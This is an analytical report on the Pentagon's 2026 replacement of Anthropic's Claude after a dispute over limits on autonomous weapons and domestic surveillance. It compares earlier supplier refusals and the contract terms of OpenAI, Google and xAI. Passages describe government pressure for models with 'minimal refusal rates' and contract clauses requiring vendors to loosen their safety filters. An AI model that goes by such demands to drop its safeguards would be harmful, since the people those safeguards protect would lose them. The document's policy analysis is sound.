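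Contractors, rather than the Pentagon, bore some of the time lost in replacing Claude. Within days of the ban, ten defense start-ups backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The firm's managing partner said that most of its companies depended on large defense contracts and so interpreted the requirement very strictly.

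It is harder to tell how much performance the military lost. Michael said the transition had "been great", that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and that they found Grok "way faster than both". He offered no measurements and was not a neutral judge. Users may also have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with an old Claude, since a department that was removing Claude had little reason to install new versions of it.

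Other officials at the same September conference spoke anonymously to Vincent about GenAI.mil. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at work that staff had not run through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and got as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems.

Most of that twelvefold difference probably has little to do with which company made the model. The official blamed the platform, which had no programming interface for connecting other software, no way to build agents and no access to email. (The Pentagon's May announcement had claimed that GenAI.mil users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, so "agent" may mean different things in the two accounts.) Claude had never been on GenAI.mil. The complaint is some evidence of what government users gave up by not having a full commercial product, but very little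 evidence of what Maven's analysts lost when Claude was removed.

### No more single suppliers

The Pentagon concluded from the dispute that it should never again depend on one model. "It's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," Michael said in May. In September he called the earlier dependence a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because a single supplier might have fallen behind its competitors. This reasoning is sound whether or not one agrees with the two limits. The policy also predates the break, since Hegseth had demanded interchangeable parts in January.

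According to Fudan University's analysis, using several providers weakens any one company's ability to enforce its own policy and shifts the effective limits to government procurement terms and rules for classified networks. In February 2026 the Pentagon would have needed months to replace a vendor. If OpenAI objected next year that the Pentagon was breaching a clause in their agreement, the Pentagon could move the disputed task to Grok, perhaps within days, because Grok and ChatGPT are both in Maven. OpenAI would be in a weaker position than Anthropic was, even if its contract were just as strict.

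The change is less complete than the list of eight companies suggests, because much of the military's access still runs through a few integrators and cloud providers. Having several models doesn't help if Palantir's software fails. But integrators are not usually the companies that write limits on surveillance or weapons, so the military's dependence on them does little to help developers.

The Pentagon could have had backup suppliers without removing Claude. One official told Axios in February that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to "set the tone" for talks with the other three developers. The chance to send those developers a message helps explain why the Pentagon was willing to pay for a full replacement.

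### The civilian agencies

Civilian agencies switched much faster. The order came on a Friday, and the following Monday, March 2, the State Department, the Treasury, and the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). Geo News' *US State Department switches to OpenAI* reports that Health and Human Services pointed employees to ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* adds the Department of Housing and Urban Development to the list. The Office of Personnel Management, NASA and the International Trade Administration told FedScoop that they had stopped using Anthropic's technology or planned to.

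The State Department's change is the best documented, and it was a downgrade. The department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Defense One (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, while Claude's ran to June 2025. Diplomats who asked about recent events therefore got answers from a model whose training data ended 13 months earlier, unless someone supplied the newer information. Staff who had built their own tools on Claude had until March 6 to move them.

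The sums were often small. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) found that the State Department's consular bureau had placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic in February. An office chatbot is also much easier to replace than a model built into an intelligence system, because the department can change the underlying model while staff keep the same screen and habits.

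These agencies do not fit the switching condition. A ban on autonomous weapons does not affect a consular officer's work, and a ban on mass surveillance usually doesn't either, so the restrictions took almost nothing away from StateChat's users. If the choice had been its own, the State Department should have kept the better model, but it switched because the president ordered it to. The civilian ban is better understood as part of the penalty for refusing than as a set of buyers escaping limits they disliked. Selling to agencies that accept its terms also cannot protect a developer if one unhappy agency can persuade the White House to act for all of them.

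### The exception for Mythos

Less than two months after the ban took effect, parts of the government started looking for ways around it. In April, Anthropic began offering a new model, Mythos Preview, to a small group of customers. On April 16, the White House and Anthropic were discussing how to deploy it in the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Even officials who disliked the company conceded that it was building tools that could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

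Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two sources, reported that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos. The agency, which collects electronic intelligence and defends government networks, is part of the Defense Department. The Pentagon was therefore arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security while one of its own agencies was using the newest one.

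The agency apparently used the model despite the ban because of its ability in cyber operations, which Breaking Defense described as significant. If no other vendor could match it, the agency would have lost a lot by obeying the ban. Anthropic's lead in this task seems to have been large enough, at least for a while, to outweigh a presidential order.

It did not win acceptance of the two limits, as far as anyone has reported. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, so the agency could use Mythos for those purposes without breaching either limit. The surveillance limit might matter a lot to an agency that intercepts communications, but the terms on which it got Mythos are not public. The case therefore shows a buyer overlooking its own ban to get a model it needed, but not whether the buyer would also have accepted a restriction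 on something it wanted to do, which is the harder test of whether a developer's limits survive.

The exception did not end the wider ban either. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) presents the episode as evidence of a divided administration. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on September 25 (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The Pentagon and Anthropic were still at an impasse in late October (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). It is unclear whether the National Security Agency was included when the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products.

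### Which terms moved

The switching cost changed more than the other two terms in the switching condition, r < g + s. In February officials expected massive disruption, but by October the Pentagon had paid for the change and had several vendors in place. Anthropic's facility clearance alone had taken 18 months. Its rivals went from signing to operational use on Maven in less than seven months, although they may have started their own vetting earlier.

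The Pentagon described Anthropic's capability lead as modest in February. The lead jumped in April for cyber work, and by September, if Michael is right, it had disappeared for Maven's users. He said that the leader changes every month, "maybe every week". The restriction's disadvantage to the Pentagon stayed about the same, since neither Anthropic's two limits nor the Pentagon's objection to them changed.

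The condition explains the timing less easily, because the Pentagon left when the switching cost was at its highest. The most likely explanation is that it was looking well ahead. The gains from leaving exceed the switching cost after s/(r − g) years, which is just under two years with the earlier values (s = 15, r = 20, g = 12). If the buyer expects rival models to improve so quickly that g stays at only 3, it is less than 11 months. Officials who thought the other companies were "just behind" could reasonably decide to leave before any replacement was ready. xAI's signature, and the prospect of OpenAI's, would have made that decision look safer long before either company's model ran on a classified network.

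The Pentagon will already have done most of the work of switching when the next developer refuses. With the switching cost s close to zero, that developer's limits will survive only while r is less than g, meaning that its model's advantage over every unrestricted alternative outweighs the burden the limits place on the Pentagon.

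## What happened when earlier suppliers refused government uses

The Pentagon finished replacing Claude only in autumn 2026, so it is too early to know what the refusal will achieve in the long run. The effects of four earlier refusals have had between one and fifteen years to emerge. All four were public, which skews the sample, because refusals that worked quietly or that companies quietly dropped are hard to find.

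### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google joined as a subcontractor for about $9 million. Thousands of its employees signed a petition against the project in 2018, and several resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse the following March.

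The Pentagon replaced Google with little trouble. The main contractor, ECS Federal, had led the AI work since 2017 and stayed on. Booz Allen Hamilton won a $751.5 million award connected with Maven in 2018, and the weapons start-up Anduril joined the same year. In December 2019, the press reported that Palantir had taken over Google's part. Nobody has reported an interruption, and Google gave nine months' notice, which made one less likely.

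Google's contribution was also easy to copy. The company said it was supplying open-source object-recognition software, which anyone could download. Labeled footage was scarcer, but the Pentagon had its own. Its contractors and staff had labeled 150,000 images by the end of 2017, and the training set later passed four million.

Use of Maven grew, with its funding rising from $70 million at the start to $221 million in fiscal 2020. The Pentagon credits Maven with supporting airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. In 2025, the spending ceiling for Maven Smart System, the software Claude was added to, rose to $1.3 billion.

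Other companies were mostly willing to do such work. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and that slow, rigid contracting was the main deterrent.

Google's restraint outlasted its effect on Maven, but it also ended. After the protest, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the pledge in February 2025 and agreed to classified work in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google learned from the episode to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal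 social network.

The protest may have contributed indirectly to the Pentagon's adoption of ethical principles for AI in February 2020, which was probably intended in part to win back technology companies. But those principles were the Pentagon's own, and it could interpret them itself.

Maven is a weaker guide to 2026 than it appears. In 2018 the Pentagon needed engineers who could train a narrow image recognizer on its footage, and many companies employed such people. No contractor could have rebuilt Claude from the Pentagon's data, but once a rival has a finished general model, the Pentagon can install it without commissioning anything new.

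### Face recognition for US police

In June 2020, during the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd, three large companies pulled back from police face recognition within four days of one another. IBM said that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said that it had no US police departments as customers for its face recognition and would not sell to them until a national law governed the technology.

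Few police departments had to replace their face-recognition software, because they bought mainly from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec, and from Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs taken from the web. In December 2019, the US government's standards institute published a large test of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, but Amazon was not among them. Amazon's best-known police user was a sheriff's office in Oregon.

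The specialists kept selling. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run almost a million searches with its software. That is the company's own figure, and nobody keeps a national count that would show whether the three withdrawals slowed the growth. They probably didn't slow it much, since the companies that withdrew had little of the market.

Where police did stop using face recognition, the usual reason was a local law. Boston banned city use in June 2020, and Portland, Oregon, followed in September. New Orleans and Virginia also passed restrictions, but loosened them in 2022. The companies may have helped the bans pass, because a legislator could point out that even the makers wanted rules. But Microsoft's condition for selling to police was a national law, and five years later Congress had not passed one.

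The three companies also limited their refusals to one type of customer. Amazon's pause applied to police in the United States, so foreign armies could still use the same technology. Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) summarizes a Guardian investigation which found that the Israeli military had used Amazon's face recognition to monitor Palestinians and had told Amazon it was doing so. Anthropic's surveillance limit similarly covers only Americans.

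Roughly a hundred developers could make a usable face recognition product, and thousands of police agencies each chose their own. In early 2026, by contrast, only a few companies could supply a leading general AI model, and one department was buying. If cheap models become good enough for a restricted use, the AI market will look more like the one for face recognition, and a developer that refuses will be about as easy to ignore as IBM was.

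### Microsoft and Unit 8200

From 2022, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, used Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. It had concluded that its own infrastructure could not hold the calls of an entire population. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, cites reporting by the Guardian and its partners that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, and that the system was meant to analyze millions of calls a day.

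Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company had trouble telling whether a customer was doing it. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) reported no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms. It said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The Guardian published its own findings on August 6. Microsoft then opened a second review and, on September 25, disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

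The second review still did not look at the stored calls. Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had never opened the customer's content and had worked from its own business records, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out because of its privacy commitments. Without those sources, the contract's restriction would have gone unenforced and the calls would have stayed on the servers.

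Microsoft cut off the unit's access seven weeks after the article was published, but the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that Microsoft told Israeli officials about the violation the week before it announced its decision.

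Israeli officials said afterwards that the unit had backed up its data and that the cutoff had not harmed operations. But according to a later court filing, the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, told the FBI that since September 2025 Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings of calls by a man accused of joining the October 7 attacks. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* attributes this to Microsoft's block. The Shin Bet had collected 50 recordings and given the FBI six.

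Both accounts could be true, since the unit may have saved the archive its analysts used but missed files belonging to another agency. The filing shows that the cutoff hurt Israel by creating an evidence problem in one prosecution, but that is a much smaller effect than ending mass surveillance.

There are signs that the surveillance moved, but it is not known whether it declined. In November 2026, Skai.gr's *Πώς παρακολουθεί το Ισραήλ τους Παλαιστίνιους με τη βοήθεια υπηρεσίας της Amazon* relayed a Guardian report that Israel's intelligence services were uploading photographs, videos and confidential information to Amazon's cloud. The report doesn't establish that the phone calls went there too. The Guardian had earlier asked Amazon whether it knew of the plan to move the calls, but the company did not answer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed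 to stringent, unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*.

The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Project Nimbus, Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, forbids either company to cut off the government, even for a use that breaks the company's normal terms. Israel therefore already had two suppliers that were barred from cutting it off when Microsoft did so. Berger expects other governments to become more cautious too, and perhaps to avoid private clouds for security work if such cutoffs become common.

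Microsoft's inquiry ended in June 2026 with the findings unchanged. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that the company is strengthening its reviews of national security contracts before signing them. Early reviews make sense because Microsoft will see little of what customers do later. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, add that it will periodically check sensitive projects for compliance.

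Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, ran the servers and could switch the service off. It was also refusing a foreign government, which could switch suppliers but could not order every US agency to drop Microsoft's products. These differences suggest that a similar refusal would be harder to enforce and more expensive for an AI developer refusing its own government.

### Execution drugs

Lethal injection is the only one of the four cases in which almost every supplier joined the refusal. Until 2010, most US states that used lethal injection began with sodium thiopental, an anesthetic whose only US maker was Hospira. Hospira planned to make the drug in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one and left the market in January 2011.

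States had already begun switching to pentobarbital, a related sedative that Oklahoma first used in December 2010. Its US supplier, the Danish company Lundbeck, responded in July 2011 by checking every order, refusing prisons in states that carried out executions, and requiring buyers to agree in writing not to resell it. The European Union placed export controls on both drugs in December 2011. Companies adopted restrictions one by one, and more than 20 had done so before Pfizer restricted seven drugs in May 2016. The New York Times reported that Pfizer's decision closed the last open-market source of federally approved drugs for executions.

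These companies could trace their product better than a software developer usually can, because drugs travel in numbered lots through a few distributors. In 2012 a distributor mistakenly shipped propofol, another anesthetic, to Missouri's prison system. The manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, wanted it back, but Missouri kept it for almost a year, then returned it in October 2013 and postponed an execution.

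Missouri carried out its next execution within six weeks, using pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy. Such pharmacies mix drugs to order from raw ingredients, so a state that uses one doesn't need an approved manufacturer. South Dakota had used compounded pentobarbital in 2012, and Texas turned to it in 2013. Thirteen states passed laws between 2011 and 2018 that hid details of executions, often including the supplier's name. These laws made it much harder for manufacturers to trace their drugs and protected pharmacies from public pressure.

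Other states tried midazolam, a sedative that had never been part of the standard method. In 2014, Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die in Oklahoma and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours in Arizona. Alabama avoided drugs by carrying out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and Louisiana followed in March 2025.

States took anywhere from weeks to more than a decade to replace the execution drugs that suppliers refused to sell them. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024. Its drugs expired in 2013, and it could not buy more until a 2023 law promised suppliers secrecy. It then found pentobarbital within months. Indiana went 15 years without an execution and spent about $900,000 on pentobarbital to resume in December 2024. Ohio has executed nobody since July 2018. Its governor feared that if the state used drug companies' products in executions,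 they would stop selling it medicines for its hospitals and other public programs.

The national figures look at first like a success for the manufacturers. These are the Death Penalty Information Center's counts, with death sentences rounded:

| Year | Executions, all US | Executions, Texas | New death sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | 35 | about 280 |
| 2010 | 46 | 17 | about 110 |
| 2016 | 20 | 7 | about 30 |
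| 2025 | 47 | 5 | just over 20 |

Executions had already halved before Hospira left the market. They then fell another 57% in only six years, so the decline sped up as the restrictions spread. But over the same six years, executions fell 59% in Texas, which never had to stop for lack of a drug, and 55% in the rest of the country. If supply had been the main cause, executions should have fallen much less in Texas than elsewhere.

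The fall in death sentences doesn't directly explain the drop in executions either. Prisoners usually wait well over a decade before execution, and almost 3,000 people were on death row in 2016, so states still had prisoners to execute. The fall in sentences suggests that juries and prosecutors were losing interest in the punishment, a change that probably also affected governors and appeal courts. Texas courts granted more stays, and several other states abolished the death penalty.

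The drug shortage caused some of the litigation, so the effects of the two are harder to separate. Each new drug or untested combination gave prisoners something to challenge in court. Oklahoma stopped executions for more than six years after it discovered in 2015 that it had used the wrong drug in one execution and nearly used it in another. Courts or governors ordered many of these delays, but states would have had less reason to try new drugs and combinations if Hospira had kept selling thiopental.

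Then the total rose to 47 in 2025, the highest since 2009, with 19 in Florida alone, while the companies' restrictions were still in place. The restrictions delayed executions for years in some states and made them more expensive, but they could not prevent a national increase once enough officials wanted one.

In some respects, an AI developer is in a stronger position than the drug makers that refused to supply executions. Many substances can kill a person, so states had alternatives, and a pharmacist can make pentobarbital from a decades-old recipe. Nobody can make a leading AI model to order, and the closest equivalent to a pharmacist's version is an open-weight model. But the drug makers gave up almost no revenue by refusing, since executions used a tiny amount of what they sold. That made a near-universal refusal much easier to reach than it would be among companies competing for Pentagon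 contracts.

Drugs also expire, so the manufacturers had a new chance to refuse every year or two. Arkansas scheduled eight executions over 11 days in April 2017 because its midazolam was about to expire, and carried out four. A copy of Claude on a classified network doesn't expire but only falls behind newer models, so a developer that stops supplying updates puts pressure on the government much more slowly.

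### Why some refusals delayed a use

The cases differ most on these points:

| Case | Capable suppliers | How many refused | How easily others could copy the product | Could the supplier trace use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Many contractors | One | Easily, with open-source tools and the buyer's own footage | Only while it worked on the project |
| Police face recognition | About 100 developers | Three | Easily, since many already had | Seldom |
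| Unit 8200 | A few large clouds | One | With difficulty at that scale | Only through billing and similar records |
| Execution drugs | More than 20 approved makers | Nearly all | Fairly easily, in a compounding pharmacy | Often, until secrecy laws |

Refusal by nearly every supplier seems to be the most important factor in delaying a government use. Only the drug makers held up a use for years, although theirs was the simplest of the four products. Their refusals left states with no approved alternative to switch to and forced them into slow, expensive searches. Microsoft's service was much harder to reproduce, but Unit 8200 needed only one willing rival to have an alternative.

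The delay is shorter when others can easily copy the product. Pharmacies that had made no promise weakened the drug makers' restrictions, and open-weight models could weaken limits shared by leading AI developers in the same way. Tracing matters because a restriction that nobody can check depends on the customer's honesty or on a leak to a newspaper.

None of the four refusals had all three advantages: a scarce product, nearly every supplier taking part, and a reliable way to trace use. In February 2026 Anthropic had only a scarce product, though it was scarcer than the products in those four cases, except perhaps cloud storage on Azure's scale.

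## What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Switching vendors frees the Pentagon from Anthropic's two limits only if the new vendors' terms are looser. OpenAI says its terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Based on the public wording, that claim is wrong about weapons and partly right about surveillance. Google's terms look weaker than OpenAI's, and very little is known about xAI's.

No complete contract is public. OpenAI has published some of its clauses, and Google's terms are known from a report in The Information that other outlets quote. In July, Senator Warren (2026) asked the Pentagon for the text of all eight classified agreements. She also asked whether it had offered any of the eight companies wording that it denied Anthropic.

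### OpenAI's original clauses

The day after signing, OpenAI published the agreement's main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but list exceptions.

The first exception bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own wherever a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". Those rules require little, so the exception does not forbid much. As Warren notes, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, requires only that designs let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic's limit would have applied even to a weapon that law and policy allowed.

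The other clauses also forbid only what was already forbidden. OpenAI's models may not be used to make high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a person. They may not be used for domestic police work except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in law enforcement, and other laws permit it. Nor may they be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of surveillance laws and orders. The clauses still add some protection, because they make an illegal use a breach of contract as well, which gives OpenAI grounds to leave.

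OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not get around a clause by loosening a rule later. The published text gives this little support. It gives a date for only one rule, the 2023 weapons directive, and the sentence citing that directive is about testing weapons rather than human control. *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, objects that contracts don't usually freeze the law at signing. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi sees a case that the contract freezes the directive but is confident that it does not freeze the surveillance laws. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would preserve a directive that already permits autonomous weapons.

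### The March amendment

OpenAI's first surveillance clause named only "private information". Axios pointed out that this left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, the gap that had worried Amodei. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, conceded that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered". After a weekend of criticism, Altman went back to Michael, and on March 2 OpenAI announced two more sentences.

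One provision says that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other says the Pentagon "understands" this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel quoted by Zvi, thought the amendment would go beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. Charlie Bullock, whom Zvi also quotes, called it a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

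The wording still leaves room for evasion. Tillipman argues "consistent with applicable laws" may limit the ban to what those laws already prohibit. She also thinks "intentionally" could exclude information about Americans that turns up during a search for something else. Carson read the clause as a hostile government lawyer would and found further gaps. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause cites, uses "surveillance" for intercepting communications, so he could argue that analyzing purchased records isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so a single search might not count as either.

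Carson's argument about "surveillance" seems weaker than his argument about single searches. His reading of "surveillance" would leave the reference to purchased data with very little effect, and courts generally avoid readings that make words pointless.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Altman described the requirement as "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to obtain than a new agreement. OpenAI has not published the text of this exclusion.

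Neither side had formally signed the amendment when Axios reported it. On May 1, OpenAI confirmed that its classified deal was the one it had announced in early March, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). That suggests the amendment took effect, but the OpenAI contract the Pentagon released in September is dated February 27, three days too early to confirm it.

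According to Zvi, who drew on public and private sources, the Pentagon softened other wording in its last talks with Anthropic but insisted that Claude be available to analyze large amounts of third-party data on Americans. Oddly, three days later it accepted a sentence from OpenAI that appears to forbid much of that analysis. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'" and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas".

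Tillipman has a better explanation, that the two companies' clauses differ in who has the power to interpret them. Anthropic wanted bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI defined its limits by laws that the Pentagon interprets. This explanation also fits Michael's complaint that a vendor should not decide what the military may do.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI's strongest argument is about its control over deployment rather than the wording of its contract. The company says other developers reduced their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety stack, the filters and monitoring software around the model. It also runs the model only in the cloud and assigns its own security-cleared staff to the work.

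The criticism of other developers is fair in Anthropic's case, since its monitoring software could not intervene. The court's findings contradict Zvi's belief in March that Anthropic's filters could block requests. If OpenAI can run and update its own filters on classified systems, it could stop a forbidden use as it happens. Tillipman, who is critical of the deal, says this ability may be the deal's most meaningful protection on paper.

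Cloud deployment does less to prevent autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argues that such a weapon would need the model to run on the device itself (at the "edge"). This is probably true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its communications, but a model in a data center can also choose a target and send it to a weapon over a data link. According to Zvi, Anthropic thought a promise to stay in the cloud made no difference because the model would always run there anyway.

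OpenAI's discretion over its filters may also conflict with the rest of the contract. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. Zvi reports that people on both sides believe a vendor could not legally design its filters to refuse lawful requests under plain "all lawful use" terms. If they are right, the March amendment matters more, because it gives OpenAI a contractual basis for blocking domestic surveillance. The weapons clause gives OpenAI no similar basis for blocking an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon's policy allows.

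Altman seemed to expect OpenAI's influence to come from the quality of its models. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman, and hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That influence would shrink if a rival's models caught up.

OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but The Intercept reports that the February 27 contract text has engineers helping government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands. The engineers might notice misuse while doing this. A section called "System Oversight" may give OpenAI further powers, but the government redacted all of it.

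OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman objects that the forbidden use would already have happened by then. A vendor in a dispute under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working and seek money later, while a vendor under an "other transaction" agreement like Anthropic's has only the rights it negotiated. In March, Tillipman could not tell which kind of agreement OpenAI had signed. The released records show the classified deal as an update to the July 2025 prototype agreement, so it was probably an "other transaction" agreement too.

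Leaving might not be possible in practice either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In its February post, OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. Records released in September show that the Pentagon asked it to do something close to that. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated contract, numbered P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed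 on February 6.

OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. Its spokesman says the document seems to be an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

There is some evidence against this. The Intercept requested only final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. When it asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but did not say when. A Pentagon aide also suggested that it might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.

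OpenAI may still be right, since a draft and a final version can have the same number and the signature doesn't show which text it refers to. The Pentagon's spokesman made a narrower denial, saying that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the February 6 version had included the phrase and the February 27 version had replaced it. The later version has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted the text below it.

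Even OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for the wording. This supports Tillipman's view that Hegseth's January memo targeted both contract terms and refusals built into models.

How much the Pentagon wanted to remove is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean removing only the refusals that interfere with normal military work. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT won't rank targets for a drone strike. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse less than its commercial model.

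### Google's terms

Google's contract names nearly the same uses as Anthropic's two limits but does much less to prevent them. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes the clause, which The Information reported. The clause says that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "should not" tends to express an expectation rather than the duty that "shall not" normally creates.

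The condition at the end weakens it further. If that condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the contract allows mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody supervises it. Anthropic had also objected to the word "appropriate" in its own negotiations. According to Zvi, the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate", and Anthropic's lawyers considered that wording a loophole.

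Under the contract, Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. By contrast, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that OpenAI claims full discretion over its own safety settings and filters. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the Google contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", which seems about right based on the reported wording.

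Google defends the deal by saying it provides access to its commercial models on standard industry terms. Its spokesperson told reporters that the company remains committed to a public and private "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The wording about oversight repeats a condition in the contract.

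One of the companies in the Pentagon's May announcement also obtained wording about oversight. A person familiar with the company's agreement told AP that under its terms, humans should oversee missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semiautonomously, and use must respect constitutional rights and civil liberties. The government already has a duty to respect constitutional rights. AP relied on one anonymous source and did not name the company. It may have been Google, whose reported terms are similar.

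### What is known about xAI

Axios reported that xAI accepted "all lawful use" terms for classified systems. The company did not comment, and none of the agreement's wording is public. In July, Warren was still asking how xAI's February terms differed from those the Pentagon announced in May.

The Intercept found no oversight section in the xAI or Google documents released in September, but the government had not yet produced either company's classified agreement, where such a section would probably be.

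Indirect evidence suggests that xAI had few objections. Axios reported that xAI and OpenAI were the only leading AI developers to bid in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, and that OpenAI's bid was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions. Altman told his staff that he assumed xAI would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want", but he was guessing about a competitor. There is no evidence that xAI obtained any limits on government use beyond those set by law.

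The known terms compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI, as amended | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Force** | Binding prohibition | Binding, but weapons clause only repeats existing rules | Mostly a statement of intent | No known limit beyond the law |
| **Who decides what is lawful** | Doesn't matter, since the limits cover lawful uses too | The Pentagon, at least at first | The Pentagon, with no veto for Google | Presumably the Pentagon |
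| **Safety filters** | Anthropic trained the model but could not block requests | OpenAI claims full discretion | Google must help adjust them on request | Unknown |
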